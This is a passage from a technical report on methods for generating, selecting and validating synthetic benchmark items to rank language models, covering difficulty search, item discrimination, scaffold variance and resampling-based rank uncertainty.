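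The difficulty of a topic was often counterintuitive. Baroque music theory was easy to translate, while concrete masonry was hard because of its specialised terms. Texts about the difference between a prison and a jail had a difficulty of 39.5, compared with 17.3 for the hardest part of the existing translation benchmarks. Topics that were hard for one system also tended to be hard for others. The ten hardest for Gemini ranked on average 31st hardest for Gemma and tenth hardest for Google Translate.

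Xu and colleagues then tested whether difficult texts rank models better than random ones. The difficult texts produced larger and more significant differences between neighbouring models, and a ranking closer to the one on the full collection. Texts chosen for the highest variance between models didn't do consistently well, which agrees with the earlier point that variance can come from noise as well as ability. The evidence is narrow, since the translation experiments used only three systems and the reference ranking came from the same collection of texts.

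The search can exploit faults in its grader. When the program MetricX guided the search, difficulty as measured by MetricX rose from 17.3 to 20.1 between 2,000 and 20,000 steps, while difficulty as measured by Gemini fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The search had found texts that MetricX misgraded rather than texts that were harder to translate. Averaging two unrelated graders reduced the problem. Another remedy is to keep one grader out of the search and stop when its measure of difficulty no longer rises.

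For knowledge questions, the program took each answer from a web page. As in Majurski and Matuszek's tests, the answer key therefore came from a source outside the generator's memory. Three configurations of Gemini determined which topics counted as hard, so a ranking that includes Gemini would need other models to choose the topics.

### Selecting items after a trial run

A researcher can also generate more items than needed, try them on a panel of models and keep the best. In *MetaEval*, Wang and colleagues estimated each item's discrimination from 80% of their 213 models, grouped similar items and kept one from each group. For the remaining 20% of models, 300 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 items predicted scores on the full benchmark with an average error of 1.2 points. Across the study's five benchmarks, errors were 5 to 8 points larger when the predictions used items with almost no discrimination.

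An error of 1.2 points is small for a pool of 213 varied models but too large to order leaders who are one point apart. The method also aims to reproduce the full test, so a subset of a saturated test will be saturated too. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, giving more weight to questions that separate models well moved two of the ten leading models by five places, though that doesn't show which order is right.

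Selecting the topics that look hardest can also overstate their difficulty. Xu and colleagues' simplest search sampled all topics evenly. The topics it picked had an estimated difficulty of 35.8 but an actual difficulty of 16.6, because many had looked hard only by luck.

Selection favors broken items in the same way. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 900 are sound and easy, 50 are sound and hard, and 50 are broken. In a trial panel of ten models, each model passes an easy item 98% of the time. On a hard item, the five better models each have a 70% chance of passing and the other five a 30% chance. On a broken item, every model has a 50% chance. The researcher keeps the items that three to seven models pass, all of which have a variance of at least 0.21.

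| Items | Written | Kept for disagreement | Also correlated above 0.3 | Also approved by a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | 900 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound and hard | 50 | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Broken | 50 | 45 | 9 | 2 |

Selecting for disagreement raises the share of broken items from 5% to about half. Requiring an item-rest correlation above 0.3 helps, but with ten models the correlation is so imprecise that a fifth of the broken items pass by luck and more than a third of the good ones fail. The last column adds a hypothetical checker that rejects 80% of broken items and 10% of sound ones. These rates are roughly consistent with IDGen's improvement from 64.8% to 90.0% usable questions. Only 28 of the 1,000 items remain, but at BenchMaker's half a cent per item, writing 10,000 items would cost about $50, so the yield matters less than the quality of the checks.

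Some flawed questions are harder to catch because their flaws favour strong models. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions, found higher discrimination in questions with shortcuts or at least two writing flaws. For example, a strong model may be better at detecting that one option is longer than the others. Such a question ranks models in the expected order without testing the intended skill, so no statistic based on right and wrong answers will reveal the flaw.

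The choice of models used to check the questions also matters. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, took 20 answers per model to each question and flagged the questions on which weaker models did better than stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of the questions with six models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% with six models from different families. On GPQA, they flagged 48% to 58% across all three of their sets of models. Half of GPQA is unlikely to be broken, and Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to read the question. Their method for selecting questions separated models 18% better than the best alternative, but they measured this on the same Qwen3 models they had used to choose the questions.

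Questions selected because they separate one panel of models need to be checked on a second panel that had no part in the selection. If they separate those models too, the separation isn't just a fit to the first panel. The second panel should include other developers' models and some at least as strong as those the test will rank, because a random split of old models can't show whether new ones would all score near the maximum.

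Selecting questions by trial results can also be unfair to the models in the trial. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail 10% of the questions, and their failures are independent. If the researcher keeps only the questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%. The ranking should therefore either leave out any model whose results were used to select questions or include only models that had the same influence on the selection.

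### When more items help

With more questions, a test's results depend less on which ones happen to be included. BenchMaker's correlation with MMLU-Pro rose from 0.898 with 125 questions per subject to 0.940 with 250 and 0.969 with 500, so the second doubling helped less than the first. BenchMaker's later questions are also harder, so if the smaller tests came from shorter runs, part of the gain may come from difficulty.

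More items from the same source can't remove a bias that they all share. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with nine benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions, and some models suit a particular scaffold better than others. For a benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

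reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

Here M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, t, grows, T/t and E/(ts) shrink toward zero, but S/s stays the same because it depends only on the number of scaffolds, s. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

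For ranking models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped far more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues found that even then, many neighbouring models were almost as likely to be in the reverse order.

Like a scaffold, the generator of a synthetic test can raise some models' scores because they suit its style, topics and mistakes. Suppose the lasting differences between models have a variance of 1, the differences in how well models suit a generator have a variance of 0.3, and chance in the selection of items adds 20 divided by the number of items. With one generator, reliability is 0.67 for 100 items, 0.75 for 500, and at most 0.77 for a test of any length. With 100 items divided among five generators, it is 0.79. A short test from several generators can therefore be more reliable than a very long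 one from a single generator, provided that the generators' biases differ. If every strong model passes the items, adding more items or generators won't help much until someone writes harder questions.

### A worked check

Suppose twelve strong models take a synthetic test with 400 items. Checking the items starts with counting how many of the models pass each one. This count should leave out weak models, because including them would make easy items look useful.

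| Models that pass | Items | Pairs each item separates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 290 | 0 |
| 11 | 50 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 to 9 | 16 | 27 to 35 |
| 4 to 6 | 10 | 32 to 36 |
| 1 to 3 | 6 | 11 to 27 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |

Every model passes the same 72.5% of the items, so the ranking depends on the 102 items that some models pass and others fail. About half of all the separated pairs come from the 32 items that one to nine models pass. Broken items are most likely to be among these 32 and the eight that no model passes, so a person should read all 40 and compare the answer keys with a source or a calculation. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise recommends inspecting items with high disagreement before releasing a test, and repeating the analysis as stronger models arrive. If nine items turn out to be broken, removing them leaves 391.

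Item-rest correlations can point to faults that the researcher missed on first reading. With twelve models, about five in every hundred items unrelated to ability would have a correlation below −0.5 by chance. The researcher should therefore reread the items with strongly negative correlations and remove only those with an identifiable fault. Deleting every item whose results conflict with the current ranking would make that ranking look more certain than it is.

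The next step is to resample the items, keeping those from the same document together, and recalculate the ranks. Suppose the leader, A, fails 12 of the 391 items and B fails 16, including three that A also fails. A then leads B in about 77% of resamples, ties in 6% and trails in 17%, which is too uncertain to call A better. The sixth-place model fails 28 items, including four that A also fails, and A leads it in more than 99% of resamples.

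If a trusted reference test exists, the researcher should take its top five models and compare their order on the two tests. If the tests agree on eight of the ten pairs, Kendall's τ is 0.6. A random order would do at least as well 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence, even though the correlation across the full pool may be much higher. If the model that wrote the questions is among the five, the researcher should repeat the comparison without it.

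The published ranking should then show A and B as tied for first. Such ties don't always form separate groups, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly ahead of C. Listing each model's range of ranks across the resamples avoids having to divide the models into groups.
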